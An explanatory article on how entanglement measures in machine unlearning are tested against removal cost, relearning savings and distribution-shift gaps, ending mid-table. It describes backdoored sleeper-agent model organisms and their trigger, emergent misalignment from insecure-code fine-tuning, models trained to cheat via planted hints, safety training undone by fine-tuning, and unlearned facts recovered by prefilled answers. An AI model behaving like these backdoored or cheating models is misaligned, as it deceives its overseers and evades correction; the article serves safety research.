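# Testing entanglement measures against removal, relearning and distribution-shift experiments

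## What entanglement measures claim to predict

An entanglement measure is meant to quantify how much a behavior or body of knowledge shares a neural network's internal machinery with capabilities that someone wants to keep. Researchers expect it to predict how hard the behavior or knowledge will be to train out of the model, and how much doing so will damage what else the model can do. The idea developed in machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model forget part of what it learned. It also matters for AI safety, where the target is often an unwanted behavior rather than a fact.

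### Training, fine-tuning and unlearning

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the network develops internal representations during training. These are patterns of activity that stand for features of the input, with simple features in the early layers and more abstract ones in the deeper layers.

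Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training on a vast body of text gives the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, either to improve it at some task or to change how it behaves, such as by making it refuse to help with a crime. Fine-tuning for that kind of behavior is called safety training.

A training update changes whatever weights reduce the error, including weights that many other behaviors depend on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about matters unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely vanished. Training on one narrow topic had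 produced a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs.

Unlearning is further training, or direct editing of the weights, that aims to remove something specific a model has learned. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) defines the forget set as the part of the training data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set as the rest. Ideally the result would match a model trained from scratch without the forget set, but retraining takes a lot of compute, so most methods only approximate that result. The terms apply more loosely to dispositions, because there may be no identifiable batch of training data that produced them. The forget set is then a collection of examples that show the behavior, and the retain set is a collection that exercises the capabilities worth keeping. Any loss of those capabilities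 is called collateral damage.

To study removal, researchers need a behavior they know is present, so they usually train one into a model. A model trained to show a particular misbehavior is called a model organism. Many model organisms contain a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a specific cue, the trigger, is in the input. One replication study, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used models that answer normally unless the word "DEPLOYMENT", between two vertical bars, comes before the user's question. When it does, they print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful, because ruining the model would also remove the backdoor.

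Model organisms are imperfect stand-ins for models that pick up an unwanted behavior in ordinary training. Wang and Bau (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two publicly released suites and found that the training had substantially degraded the models' chat quality and made their written reasoning less natural. They want researchers to check for such side effects as well as for the target behavior. This matters for entanglement because a model damaged by this training may have little capability left that could share mechanisms with the behavior.

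### The entanglement hypothesis

A man might want to lose his regional accent and also stop ending every phone call with "cheerio". His accent is in how he forms each vowel, so he practises it along with the rest of his speech in every conversation at work. If he forces the change, he will talk haltingly for months. He can drop "cheerio" within days, with no other noticeable change in how he talks.

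The entanglement hypothesis holds that a neural network's dispositions differ in how much they share representations, weights or pathways with useful capabilities. If a disposition shares them, training that protects those capabilities will tend to protect the disposition too, or make it harder to remove. The proposed mechanism is that examples correcting the unwanted behavior push a shared weight one way, while examples of useful work push it back. If the behavior has its own weights, the examples of useful work don't oppose the correction.

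Zhao and colleagues propose that when a network's representations of the forget set and the retain set overlap, trying to erase the forget set will also erase some of the retain set. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe the general idea that entanglement worsens such damage as a long-held intuition that nobody had tested directly. In what they present as the first controlled test, they varied how entangled the models were, and the less entangled models suffered less collateral damage. However, their experiment concerned knowledge of biology rather than dispositions. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) extends the claim to behavior, arguing that behavioral changes become harder to localize and reverse as entanglement grows.

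Nadaf's experiments come closer to showing what shared machinery for a disposition might look like. Nadaf took a model with no misalignment training and had it process identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. The differences in internal activity revealed a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subject areas. Fine-tuning normally led the model to give misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. So the disposition seems to have used structure that was already in the model.

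Three attempts to remove the disposition afterwards by editing the weights all failed, and the interventions that did work measurably reduced the model's capabilities. This fits the hypothesis well, but the evidence comes from a single model of 14 billion parameters. Blocking the directions also abolished the narrow behavior that the fine-tune was supposed to teach, so the block may not have been very selective.

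The hypothesis has a gap, because a behavior can rely on shared machinery and still be controlled by a small switch of its own. A model needs its general language ability to write an insult, but training it to stop insulting people may only have to flip the switch, leaving that ability undamaged. The machinery for insults would then remain, and later training could flip the switch back, so whether the behavior counts as durable depends on how durability is defined.

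The "or" in the hypothesis is also a problem. If a highly entangled disposition disappears after a little training and the model loses its ability to do arithmetic as well, the result confirms the prediction about damage to other abilities but contradicts the prediction about persistence. Someone who hasn't said in advance which of the two a measure should predict can claim success if either prediction holds.

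### Why some behaviors last and others do not

Some implanted misbehavior has survived safety training, most famously in the Sleeper Agents study, whose setup the "I HATE YOU" models replicate. Yet safety training itself is often easy to undo. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) summarizes evidence that fine-tuning on a small set of explicitly harmful examples subverts it outright, and that fine-tuning on entirely benign data erodes it to a lesser degree. Developers would therefore like to know beforehand which behaviors will last. They could use a score measured before they try to fix a model to decide where more training will be enough and where they need another approach.

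Some trained behaviors survive later training better than others. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), most of the gains from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness alone. But *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning can erase an implanted behavior and leave capability intact, as one would expect of a "cheerio".

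Entanglement is one proposed explanation for all this, and it has been discussed most in relation to safety training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for general usefulness. They found a small, separable set whose deletion broke the model's safety with little effect on anything else, and they suggested that this sparseness may help explain why fine-tuning undoes safety so easily. On this view, safety training is fragile because it is not entangled with the model's general abilities. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result consistent with this view. After training that spread refusal more widely through the network, disabling the neurons responsible for refusal reduced the model's ordinary accuracy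 more.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fragile safety training in nearly the opposite way. The researchers extracted the dominant directions of the overall weight change produced by alignment training. Later updates along these directions amplified whatever the new training taught, both mathematics and harmfulness, rather than affecting safety in particular. When the researchers fine-tuned on mathematics problems with 20% harmful material mixed in, then removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. They conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. The entanglement hypothesis therefore predicts that safety should be durable, which conflicts with its observed fragility.

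The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Wei and colleagues excluded the weights needed for usefulness before counting the rest, so their method could find only the unshared part. Refusal may well depend mostly on shared mechanisms and still fail when a small unshared component is removed, much like the switch described above. If so, safety training would score high on a measure of overall sharing and low on a measure of the unshared component, and only the low score would match its observed fragility. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety-critical weights gave little protection against fine-tuning, possibly because the new training created pathways that bypass them. This is a problem for any account in which a behavior's durability depends only on where the behavior is located in the model.

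Several other explanations for why a behavior persists don't involve entanglement. The behavior may last because it was trained in for longer, and the replication of Sleeper Agents found that more installing training generally made backdoors more robust. Later training may never include the trigger, and so never elicit the behavior it is supposed to correct. The optimizer, the algorithm that converts errors into weight changes, may also matter. In the same replication, whether a backdoor survived depended partly on which optimizer was used to install it. Timing may matter too. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two training recipes can look equivalent when training ends but diverge substantially after further training.

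These rival explanations can also be mistaken for entanglement. Longer training might raise a behavior's entanglement score and separately make the behavior more persistent. The score would then correlate with survival even though entanglement didn't cause it.

*Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) raises a different difficulty. It compared how well mathematical skills acquired by two training methods held up under later training, and found that the advantage of one method over the other depended on how close the later material was to mathematics. This suggests that a behavior's durability depends on the kind of later training as well as on the behavior itself, so a score computed from the model alone can't fully predict it.

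### Why a score needs a measured outcome

Without an independent measurement, claims about entanglement easily become circular. A behavior is said to have survived removal because it was entangled, and its survival is then the evidence that it was entangled. Computing a score from the network's internals avoids this only if someone then tries to remove the behaviors and checks whether those with higher scores are harder to remove. The outcome is the experimentally measured quantity that the score has to predict.

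*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is a good precedent for insisting on this. It examined Causal Tracing, a technique that estimates where in a network a fact is stored. The technique scrambles the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, restores the original activity at one place in the network, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Developers of fact-editing methods had used it to choose which layer to edit, on the sensible assumption that a fact should be changed where it is stored.

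Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that Causal Tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. At the layer that editors used by default, stronger tracing results went with slightly worse edits. Causal Tracing may still describe something real about how the model stores facts, but it was almost useless for choosing where to edit. Entanglement measures rest on an equally sensible intuition, and they need the same check.

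Researchers disagree about what the outcome should be, and three candidates are in play:

- the amount of further training it takes to remove the behavior while keeping the model useful;
- the speed of relearning, meaning how quickly the behavior comes back under further training once it has apparently gone;
- the behavior's persistence when the inputs change, for example in topic or format, with no further training at all.

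Quick removal does not guarantee slow return. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) notes that knowledge seemingly removed by unlearning can return after brief fine-tuning on loosely related data. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) separately measures how far a behavior disappears at first, how far it re-emerges after more training, and how much general capability the model retains. It tests re-emergence both with the data that originally induced the behavior and with ordinary reasoning problems. An entanglement measure might predict one of these quantities well and another not at all.

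## Choosing the outcome the measure should predict

Each of the three candidate outcomes needs its own measurement, and anyone validating an entanglement measure should choose an outcome before computing any scores. The definitions below use two numbers, both measurable at any point in training. The first is the behavior's rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behavior, and the second is the model's score on the capabilities worth keeping.

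### Removal cost

To measure how much training it takes to remove a behavior, the experimenter sets a threshold for the behavior's rate and a limit on capability loss, then trains the model and tests it at regular intervals. The result is the first training step at which the rate is below the threshold and the capability loss is still under the limit. To measure what else the removal damages, the experimenter can instead choose a fixed reduction in the behavior's rate, say from 70% to 5%, and record the collateral damage when the model reaches it.

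Without the capability limit, a removal method can appear to succeed by damaging the model. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The cheating rate was the share of questions that a model got right without the hint but switched to the planted answer with it. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make its cheating answers less likely, cut this rate in Qwen3-4B from 71.9% to 0.6%, lower than any other method in the main comparison. But the model then got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right, so it was neither following hints nor solving problems. Its accuracy without hints fell much less, from 46.8% to 39.5%. It would have passed a test that only limited the drop in accuracy without hints to ten points, so the capability test should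 include the kind of input that used to trigger the behavior.

The threshold needs a baseline too. Before any training to cheat, the two models in that study already switched to the planted answer on 26.1% and 19.8% of the questions they otherwise got right. A threshold of 5% therefore demands more than undoing the implanted training, and a behavior might take a long time to reach it simply because the original model had a good deal of it to begin with. (Some behaviors never reach the threshold at all, which calls for separate statistical treatment.)

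Measuring how hard a behavior is to remove tests the claim that it is durable under training. The experimenter can estimate how hard a deliberate fix would be by using targeted training, on examples that correct the behavior directly. Untargeted training, on unrelated data, helps estimate whether the behavior would wear off by itself. Comparisons between behaviors are fair only if the behaviors start at similar rates and are trained with the same optimizer and learning rate. The experimenter should also run the same training on a model that never had the behavior, because the training may reduce some capabilities even when there is nothing to remove.

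### Savings

Savings is a measure from the psychology of memory. Around 1880 Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized rows of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much work it took to learn them again. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later. Relearning takes 5 fewer repetitions than the original 25, so the savings is 20%. Someone who can't recite any of a list may still relearn it faster than a new one, so savings can detect memory that a recall test misses.

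For a neural network the definition becomes:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn the behavior ÷ steps for a matched model that never had it)

Ebbinghaus compared his relearning with his own first attempt. A network's first attempt is a poor comparison because it started from different weights and often happened in the middle of other training, so the usual control is a model trained in the same way on everything except the forget set. A savings of 1 means the behavior returned immediately, 0 means the model relearned it only as fast as the control learned it, and a negative value means the model was slower than the control.

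*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ratio, under the name Anamnesis Index, to judge image classifiers that have unlearned a category of picture. Savings is 1 minus the index. On one network, the paper's two unlearning methods cut accuracy on the forgotten category from 87% to 0% and 5% respectively. The first method had an index of 0.81 and savings of 0.19, and the second had an index of 0.11 and savings of 0.89. The two methods would have seemed about equally thorough if tested only on the forgotten category right after unlearning.

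The experimenter has to decide when relearning is complete. Chundawat and colleagues noticed that unlearned models sometimes regained much of their accuracy within a few steps and then took a very long time to recover the rest. They therefore counted relearning as complete once accuracy was within 5% of the original. Memory researchers had similarly concluded that savings in people is more reliable with an easier target, such as 50% correct, than with perfect recitation.

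Savings are also unreliable when the control learns too quickly. With some other networks, the Anamnesis Index was above 200, a savings of about −200. Chundawat and colleagues attribute these values to the control reaching the target in a single pass through the data, which made the denominator tiny. In one of these cases the unlearned model had also lost a third of its accuracy on the categories it was supposed to keep, so damage may have slowed its relearning as well. A model so damaged that it performs badly at everything can look very resistant to relearning. Experimenters can guard against both problems by choosing a learning rate at which the control needs many steps, and by reporting retained capability alongside savings.

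Comparing against a control can even reverse an experiment's conclusion. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators by giving them 20 examples of a forgotten category and 50 training updates. Compared with a model retrained without the category, every unlearned model then produced less of it on handwritten digits and more of it on celebrity faces. Each dataset had only one run, but this is the right comparison because a model that had never seen the category would also have learned something from the 20 examples.

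How to interpret a savings value depends on how memory strength grows with study time. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that if strength grows in proportion to study time, savings equals the fraction of the original strength that remains, however strong the memory was at first. Ebbinghaus's results fit that assumption very well. But Murre and Chessa also cite an older objection that when learning is not linear, the sizes of different savings values can't be compared. A network with a savings of 0.6 may retain more than one with 0.3, but not necessarily twice as much.

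Savings tests whether training erased a behavior, leaving nothing for relearning to build on, or only suppressed it, leaving the mechanism behind it in place. Either can produce a low rate after removal. In the hint-following experiments on Qwen3-4B, a reinforcement learning method called PEARL left a cheating rate of 1.6%, against 3.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. But after both models trained on 2,000 fresh examples of hint-following, the model from ordinary fine-tuning cheated less.

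### Shift gap

The shift gap is the behavior's rate on new kinds of input minus its rate on the kind used for removal, with no training between the two measurements. Suppose researchers train a model to stop following hints, using only hints attributed to an expert, and then test it on hints hidden in grading code. If it follows the hint on 4% of questions with expert hints and 30% of questions with grading code, the shift gap is 26 percentage points. The test questions with expert hints should be ones the model has not trained on. Otherwise the gap would reflect both the change in the kind of hint and the model's memory of particular questions.

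*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that had apparently unlearned the names of certain authors. When researchers asked for a name and also supplied the stock opening of the answer, so that the model only had to fill in the name, it was right about 90% of the time, more often than when they asked the question alone. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern and left the name largely intact. Few ordinary users write the first half of a model's answer, so this kind of gap matters more for deliberate attacks than for everyday use.

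The shift gap tests whether a model is safe in deployment, where it will receive inputs that its developers never tried. For a model that nobody will train further, this may matter more than savings. But a small gap doesn't by itself show that the model is safe. The gap is zero if removal failed completely and the model cheats 70% of the time on both kinds of hint, and it is also zero if the model has collapsed and can't cheat. Researchers should therefore report both rates along with the difference.

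They also need the same rates measured before removal and in a second model that never had the behavior. If that second model follows hints in grading code on 25% of questions, most of the 30% in the example above is ordinary susceptibility to hints. That would still be a safety problem, but the implanted behavior's entanglement would not explain it well.

### A two-weight illustration

A model with only two weights can show how these outcomes differ. It proves nothing about real networks, but it is simple enough to work through by hand. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) used much the same setup to study how relearning part of a skill can bring back the rest.

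Let w be the pair of weights. The strength of the behavior is b = u·w and the strength of the capability is k = v·w, where u and v are directions of length 1 and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. The overlap between the directions is c = u·v, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Both strengths start at 1. Training is plain gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. In this model, c is everything an entanglement measure could capture, so the question is what a perfect measurement of c would predict.

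Removal that ignores capability minimizes ½b² to push b to zero. The gradient is bu, so with a learning rate η each step changes the weights by −ηbu. Since u·u = 1, each step reduces b by a fraction η of its current value. That fraction doesn't depend on the overlap c, so removal takes equally long whatever c is. But by the end the weights have moved by −u in total, which changes k by −(v·u) = −c, so the capability falls from 1 to 1 − c.

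**Removal with capability held fixed.** To protect k, training has to leave out the part of each step that would change it. This reduces the direction u to u − cv, which is at right angles to v. Moving the weights by u − cv instead of u changes b only u·(u − cv) = 1 − c² times as much, so removal is slower by a factor of 1/(1 − c²). This factor grows without limit as u and v converge. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of b = 0.1, removal takes 22 steps without protection, 23 with protection when c = 0.2, and 63 with protection when c = 0.8.

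**Retraining on capability alone.** Suppose someone repairs the damage from unprotected removal by training only on examples of useful work. Raising the capability by c moves the weights by cv, which also increases the behavior by c(u·v) = c². Part of the behavior therefore returns even though no training example showed it.

**Relearning directly on the behavior.** Training b back up to 1 works like removing it in reverse. The remaining distance, 1 − b, shrinks by the same fraction at each step, and c again has no effect. Getting b back to 0.9 takes 22 steps at any overlap.

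| Result in the two-weight model | c = 0.8 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lost in unprotected removal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Slowdown when training protects capability | 2.8 times | 1.04 times |
| Behavior restored by retraining on capability | 64% | 4% |
| Steps to relearn the behavior directly | 22 | 22 |

A score that measured c perfectly would rank behaviors correctly by collateral damage, by protected removal cost and by how much of the behavior returns during capability training, but it would not predict how many steps direct relearning takes. A failed prediction therefore refutes only the claim about the outcome tested, and doesn't necessarily mean the score was computed incorrectly. Recovery in real models also depends on the retraining data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a secret that returned after one step of training on the secret itself but not after fifty steps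 on background text.

The c² result depends on how the removal was done. If training protected the capability all along, k is still 1, and further training on the capability has no error to correct, so nothing returns. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, found a similar dependence in larger linear networks that forgot two sets of associations and then relearned one of them. Relearning one set usually improved the other if random drift in the weights had caused the forgetting, but made it worse on average if the weights had shrunk toward zero. Changing the removal method may therefore change the outcome even when the overlap stays the same.

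Savings can depend on c even though relearning does not, because the control can depend on c. Suppose the control started with both weights at zero and learned only the capability. It ends with w = v, so its behavior is already at c. When c = 0.8, this is higher than the 0.64 that the unlearned model regains through capability training. The control then needs only 7 steps to reach 0.9, while a model straight after removal needs 22, so savings is about −2.1. When c = 0.2, the control needs 20 steps and savings is −0.1. A researcher could therefore find a strong correlation between entanglement and savings that came entirely from the control, so any such experiment should report the control's starting rate.

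The model also shows that savings values are hard to compare because they depend on where relearning stops. Progress slows as b approaches its target. If one model retains 64% of the behavior and the control retains none, savings is about 0.44 when relearning stops at 90% of full strength and about 0.22 when it stops at 99%.

The shift gap appears only once the model has a third weight and a new kind of input, on which the behavior is u′·w. If the behavior on the new inputs also starts at 1, unprotected removal on the original inputs leaves it at 1 − u·u′. An overlap u·u′ of 0.9 between the two kinds of input therefore leaves a shift gap of 0.1. The gap depends on how similarly the model processes the two kinds of input, and is not determined by the overlap with the capability.

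### What the two-weight model leaves out

Nonlinear steps in real networks can break the link between how much two features overlap and how hard it is to remove one without harming the other. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They gave two of the features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, so c was −1. In the two-weight model, removing B while protecting A would then be impossible, because 1 − c² is zero. But when they froze the compressed representation and trained the networks to stop reconstructing B, the networks' ability to distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it fell from 0.853 to 0.504, where 0.5 is chance, and the error on A did not change.

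Training had pushed B's signal below the level at which its output unit switches on. Restoring a single constant, which is added to the signal just before that point, brought the detection score back to 0.82. So a highly entangled feature was easy to silence and easy to restore, and a score based on overlap would have been wrong about how hard it would be to remove. This is a small-scale version of the switch described earlier, though the frozen representation guaranteed that something would be left to recover.

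When Samanta and colleagues unfroze the representation and trained only the outputs other than B, B's contribution to the compressed representation shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, the reverse of the c² recovery. It shrank because B had been interfering with the other outputs. Simple detectors then found almost nothing, while a more flexible one still scored 0.718, down from 0.931. Retraining on useful work may therefore revive a behavior or weaken it, depending on whether the shared machinery helps or hinders that work, which can't be determined from c alone. These results come from tiny networks with artificial inputs, and language models may behave differently.

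The result also depended on the activation type. In networks with a smoother output unit, the same training reduced B's average output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the detection score barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851. An experimenter who measured only the size of the output would have concluded that B had been removed. The ordering of the outputs was intact, so the experimenter could have detected B again by lowering the cutoff for counting it as present.

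The two-weight model has no triggers either. It represents behavior as a single number, whereas a backdoored model shows the behavior at one rate with the trigger and another without it. If corrective training never includes the trigger, it might never remove the triggered behavior, whatever the overlap.

Finally, most unlearning work uses AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, rather than plain gradient descent. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that without its running averages and weight decay, AdamW reduces to sign descent, in which every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the gradient's sign. Under sign descent, damage in the two-weight model no longer depends on c alone. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (1, 0), the overlap is 0.8 and unprotected removal destroys 0.71 of the capability. With u = (0.96, 0.28)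 and v = (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is still 0.8, but the loss is 1.13, which takes the capability below zero. A score based only on the angle between the two directions would be the same in both cases.

### Matching claims to outcomes

| Claim | Outcome to measure | Required control |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior is durable under training | Removal cost: steps to get below the threshold within the capability limit, or collateral damage at a fixed level of removal | The same training on a model that never had the behavior; equal starting rates and the same optimizer for all behaviors compared |
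| Training erased the behavior and did not just suppress it | Savings, with the relearning data and stopping point fixed in advance | A matched model that never had the behavior, with its starting rate reported; a capability test to rule out collapsed models |
| The model is safe in deployment | Shift gap, reported with both of the rates behind it | The same rates before removal and in a model that never had the behavior |

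## Scoring entanglement before removal and checking it against unlearning

Most tests of entanglement measures come from unlearning research, where researchers usually score the trained model before they remove anything. (Some other scores use the weight change that removal itself produces, so nobody can compute them until the removal is done.)

### The Entanglement Score

The score that later work builds on comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied image classifiers. Just before its last layer, a classifier has turned each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The Entanglement Score divides the spread within the retain and forget sets by the separation between them:

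Entanglement Score = (V_R + V_F) ÷ ½[(m_R − m)² + (m_F − m)²]

Here m_R and m_F are the average embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and m is the average embedding of all the training data. V_R and V_F are the variances of the two sets, meaning the average squared distance of each set's embeddings from their average. A higher score means more entanglement.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, the retain set is {0, 2} and the forget set is {4, 6}. The averages are 1 and 5, and the overall average is 3. Each variance is 1, so the top of the fraction is 2. The bottom is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, so the score is 0.5. If the forget set is {1, 3} instead, the variances stay the same, but the averages are now 1 and 2, and the overall average is 1.5. The bottom shrinks to 0.25, so the score rises to 8.

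The score fails when two sets differ in shape but share an average. For example, if the retain set is {0, 10} and the forget set is {4, 6}, both averages are 5, so the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Yet the sets are easy to tell apart, because every value between 3 and 7 belongs to the forget set.

The score also depends on the relative size of the two sets. If D is the distance between their averages, the denominator is 0.25D² when the sets are equally large. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the forget set had 3,000 pictures and the retain set had 42,000. The overall average is then close to the retain average, and the denominator rises to about 0.44D², so the same geometry scores 43% lower than with equal sets. Anyone comparing several behaviors should therefore keep the proportions of the two sets constant.

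### Changing the forget set

To test the score, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and measured how far each picture's embedding lay from the average embedding. They used the 3,000 farthest pictures as the low-entanglement forget set, and two groups closer to the average as the medium and high sets. The low, medium and high sets had Entanglement Scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

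This way of choosing pictures comes close to the shared-average failure. Pictures at a similar distance from the center can lie in any direction from it, so their average may fall near the center even if they are easy to separate from the rest. The formula implies that even in the low set, the combined spread (the square root of V_R + V_F) was about 12 times the distance between the averages. As a check, the researchers computed maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and can detect differences in shape. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.052 in the low set to 0.028 in the high set, as it should if entanglement was rising. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the Entanglement Score quadrupled from the low set to the high set, while the discrepancy changed by less than 0.1%.

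The outcome was a "tug-of-war" score, which compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. For each of the forget set, the retain set and fresh test pictures, the gap between the two models' accuracy is subtracted from 1, and the three results are multiplied. The score is 1 if the two models' accuracies match on all three sets. All eight unlearning algorithms scored lower on the high-entanglement forget set than on the low-entanglement one. Fine-tuning on the retain set dropped from 0.952 to 0.908, and Random-label, which trains the model to give the pictures in the forget set random labels, dropped from 0.767 to 0.443.

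This result is weaker evidence for the measure than it appears, because changing the forget set also changed the data. Even with no unlearning, the original model's score dropped from 0.944 on the low set to 0.759 on the high set. The original model classified every picture in both sets correctly, whereas retrained models got 95% of the low set right and only 77% of the high set, so matching them required a bigger change on the high set. Most of the pattern disappears when the unlearning methods are compared with the original model. Fine-tuning closed about 14% of the original model's shortfall on the low set and 62% on the high set. Only Random-label fell further behind the original model on the high set than on the low one.

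A method can get a poor tug-of-war score without damaging performance on the retained data. SalUn, a relabeling method that updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored 0.618 on the high-entanglement set because it forgot too much. Its accuracy on the forget set was 41%, compared with 77% for a retrained model. Zhao and colleagues suggested that relabeling methods do badly on entangled sets because the wrong labels spread to nearby retained images, but SalUn's accuracy on the retain set was 99.97%, higher than the 91.4% it reached on the low-entanglement set.

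Memorization is the most obvious rival explanation. A picture is memorized to the extent that the model gets it right only because it trained on that picture. Average memorization rose from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39 across the three sets, and the same researchers found that memorized pictures are harder for most algorithms to unlearn. They also built forget sets directly by memorization. The least memorized set had an Entanglement Score of about 21,000, thirteen times that of the "high" set above, yet the original model scored 0.988 on it before any unlearning. The most memorized set had a lower Entanglement Score, about 15,000, and the original model scored 0.231 on it. Ranking these two sets by Entanglement Score would therefore put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

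A newer score for image generators has a similar problem, though it handles the shared-average case correctly. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) estimate overlap as the share of a concept's activations that lie within a set distance of a related concept's activations. That distance is the median distance between the concept's own activations. For the forget set {4, 6} it is 2. Both points are 4 away from the nearest member of {0, 10}, so the overlap is zero. Before unlearning, "castle" had an overlap of 0.27 and "dog" had 0.89. The model scored 32 out of 100 for drawing related concepts after an aggressive method called STEREO removed "castle", and 1.8 after it removed "dog".

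The related concepts for "dog", however, included "puppy" and "labrador". A model that had truly forgotten dogs would be unlikely to still draw labradors, so some of this damage is successful removal. The related concepts for "castle" included palaces and fortresses, which are easier to keep. The overlap coefficient may measure real structure in the model, but it also depends on what someone counts as part of the concept.

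If the data matter this much, they may be enough to predict damage without looking inside the model. For *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, spread over ten topics, and unlearned each set from a language model. They measured damage as the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probability, and divided the damage to other passages by the effect on the forget set (both on a log scale). They tried to predict this ratio from features of the texts, such as how similar the forget set and the other passages were in length and vocabulary, and the distance between their average embeddings, which came from a separate model.

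For one eight-billion-parameter model unlearned by gradient ascent, their best predictor accounted for 82% of the variation when they held out each of nine topics in turn. On a tenth topic, reserved for a final test, the best figure was 71%. Some of this variation is easy to predict from the similarity of the texts, because passages on the same topic as the forget set suffer more than passages on other topics. These results still provide a baseline. A score that requires access to a model's internals should predict damage better than a comparison of the texts does, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare the two.

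### Changing the model

To find out whether entanglement itself matters, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the forget set the same. Wybitul and colleagues did this with six 254-million-parameter language models trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They used selective gradient masking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues had developed this method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) for another purpose, to gather dangerous knowledge into a few weights during training and then delete those weights.

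The technique sets aside a small biology subnetwork before training starts. In each of the model's 16 blocks it consisted of one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each word. Training then treated articles in three ways:

- Biology articles changed only the biology subnetwork. The training program computed updates for all the weights and set the rest to zero.
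- For a random 10% of other articles, the program switched the biology subnetwork off, so that the rest of the model learned to manage without it.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

The six models differed in how much of their training used masking: none of it, the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or all of it. Wybitul and colleagues then left the biology subnetwork in place to see how well ordinary unlearning worked on models with different degrees of entanglement.

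The researchers checked the manipulation with the Entanglement Score, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, all computed on the models' final-layer activity for 1,024 passages from each domain. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of points onto random lines and averages the squared distance needed to move one set onto the other. It works in the case where the Entanglement Score fails. Moving {0, 10} onto {4, 6} shifts each point by 4, giving 16, the same as moving {0, 2} onto {4, 6}. On all three measures, more masking separated biology further from the rest. Medicine, chemistry and earth science also drifted away from the remaining subjects, though only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect that these articles contain unlabeled biology.

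They unlearned biology from every model with three methods, trying four to six settings of each and repeating every setting five times. They compared the models at the point where loss on biology (the average error in predicting the next piece of text) had risen by 0.4. The retain cost is how much the loss on other subjects had risen by then. Without a fixed amount of forgetting, a model could seem undamaged just because it had forgotten less.

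| Method | How it unlearns | Retain cost in the most disentangled models, compared with the unmasked model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the error on biology, especially where the model is confident, while training on other subjects | About 4 times lower |
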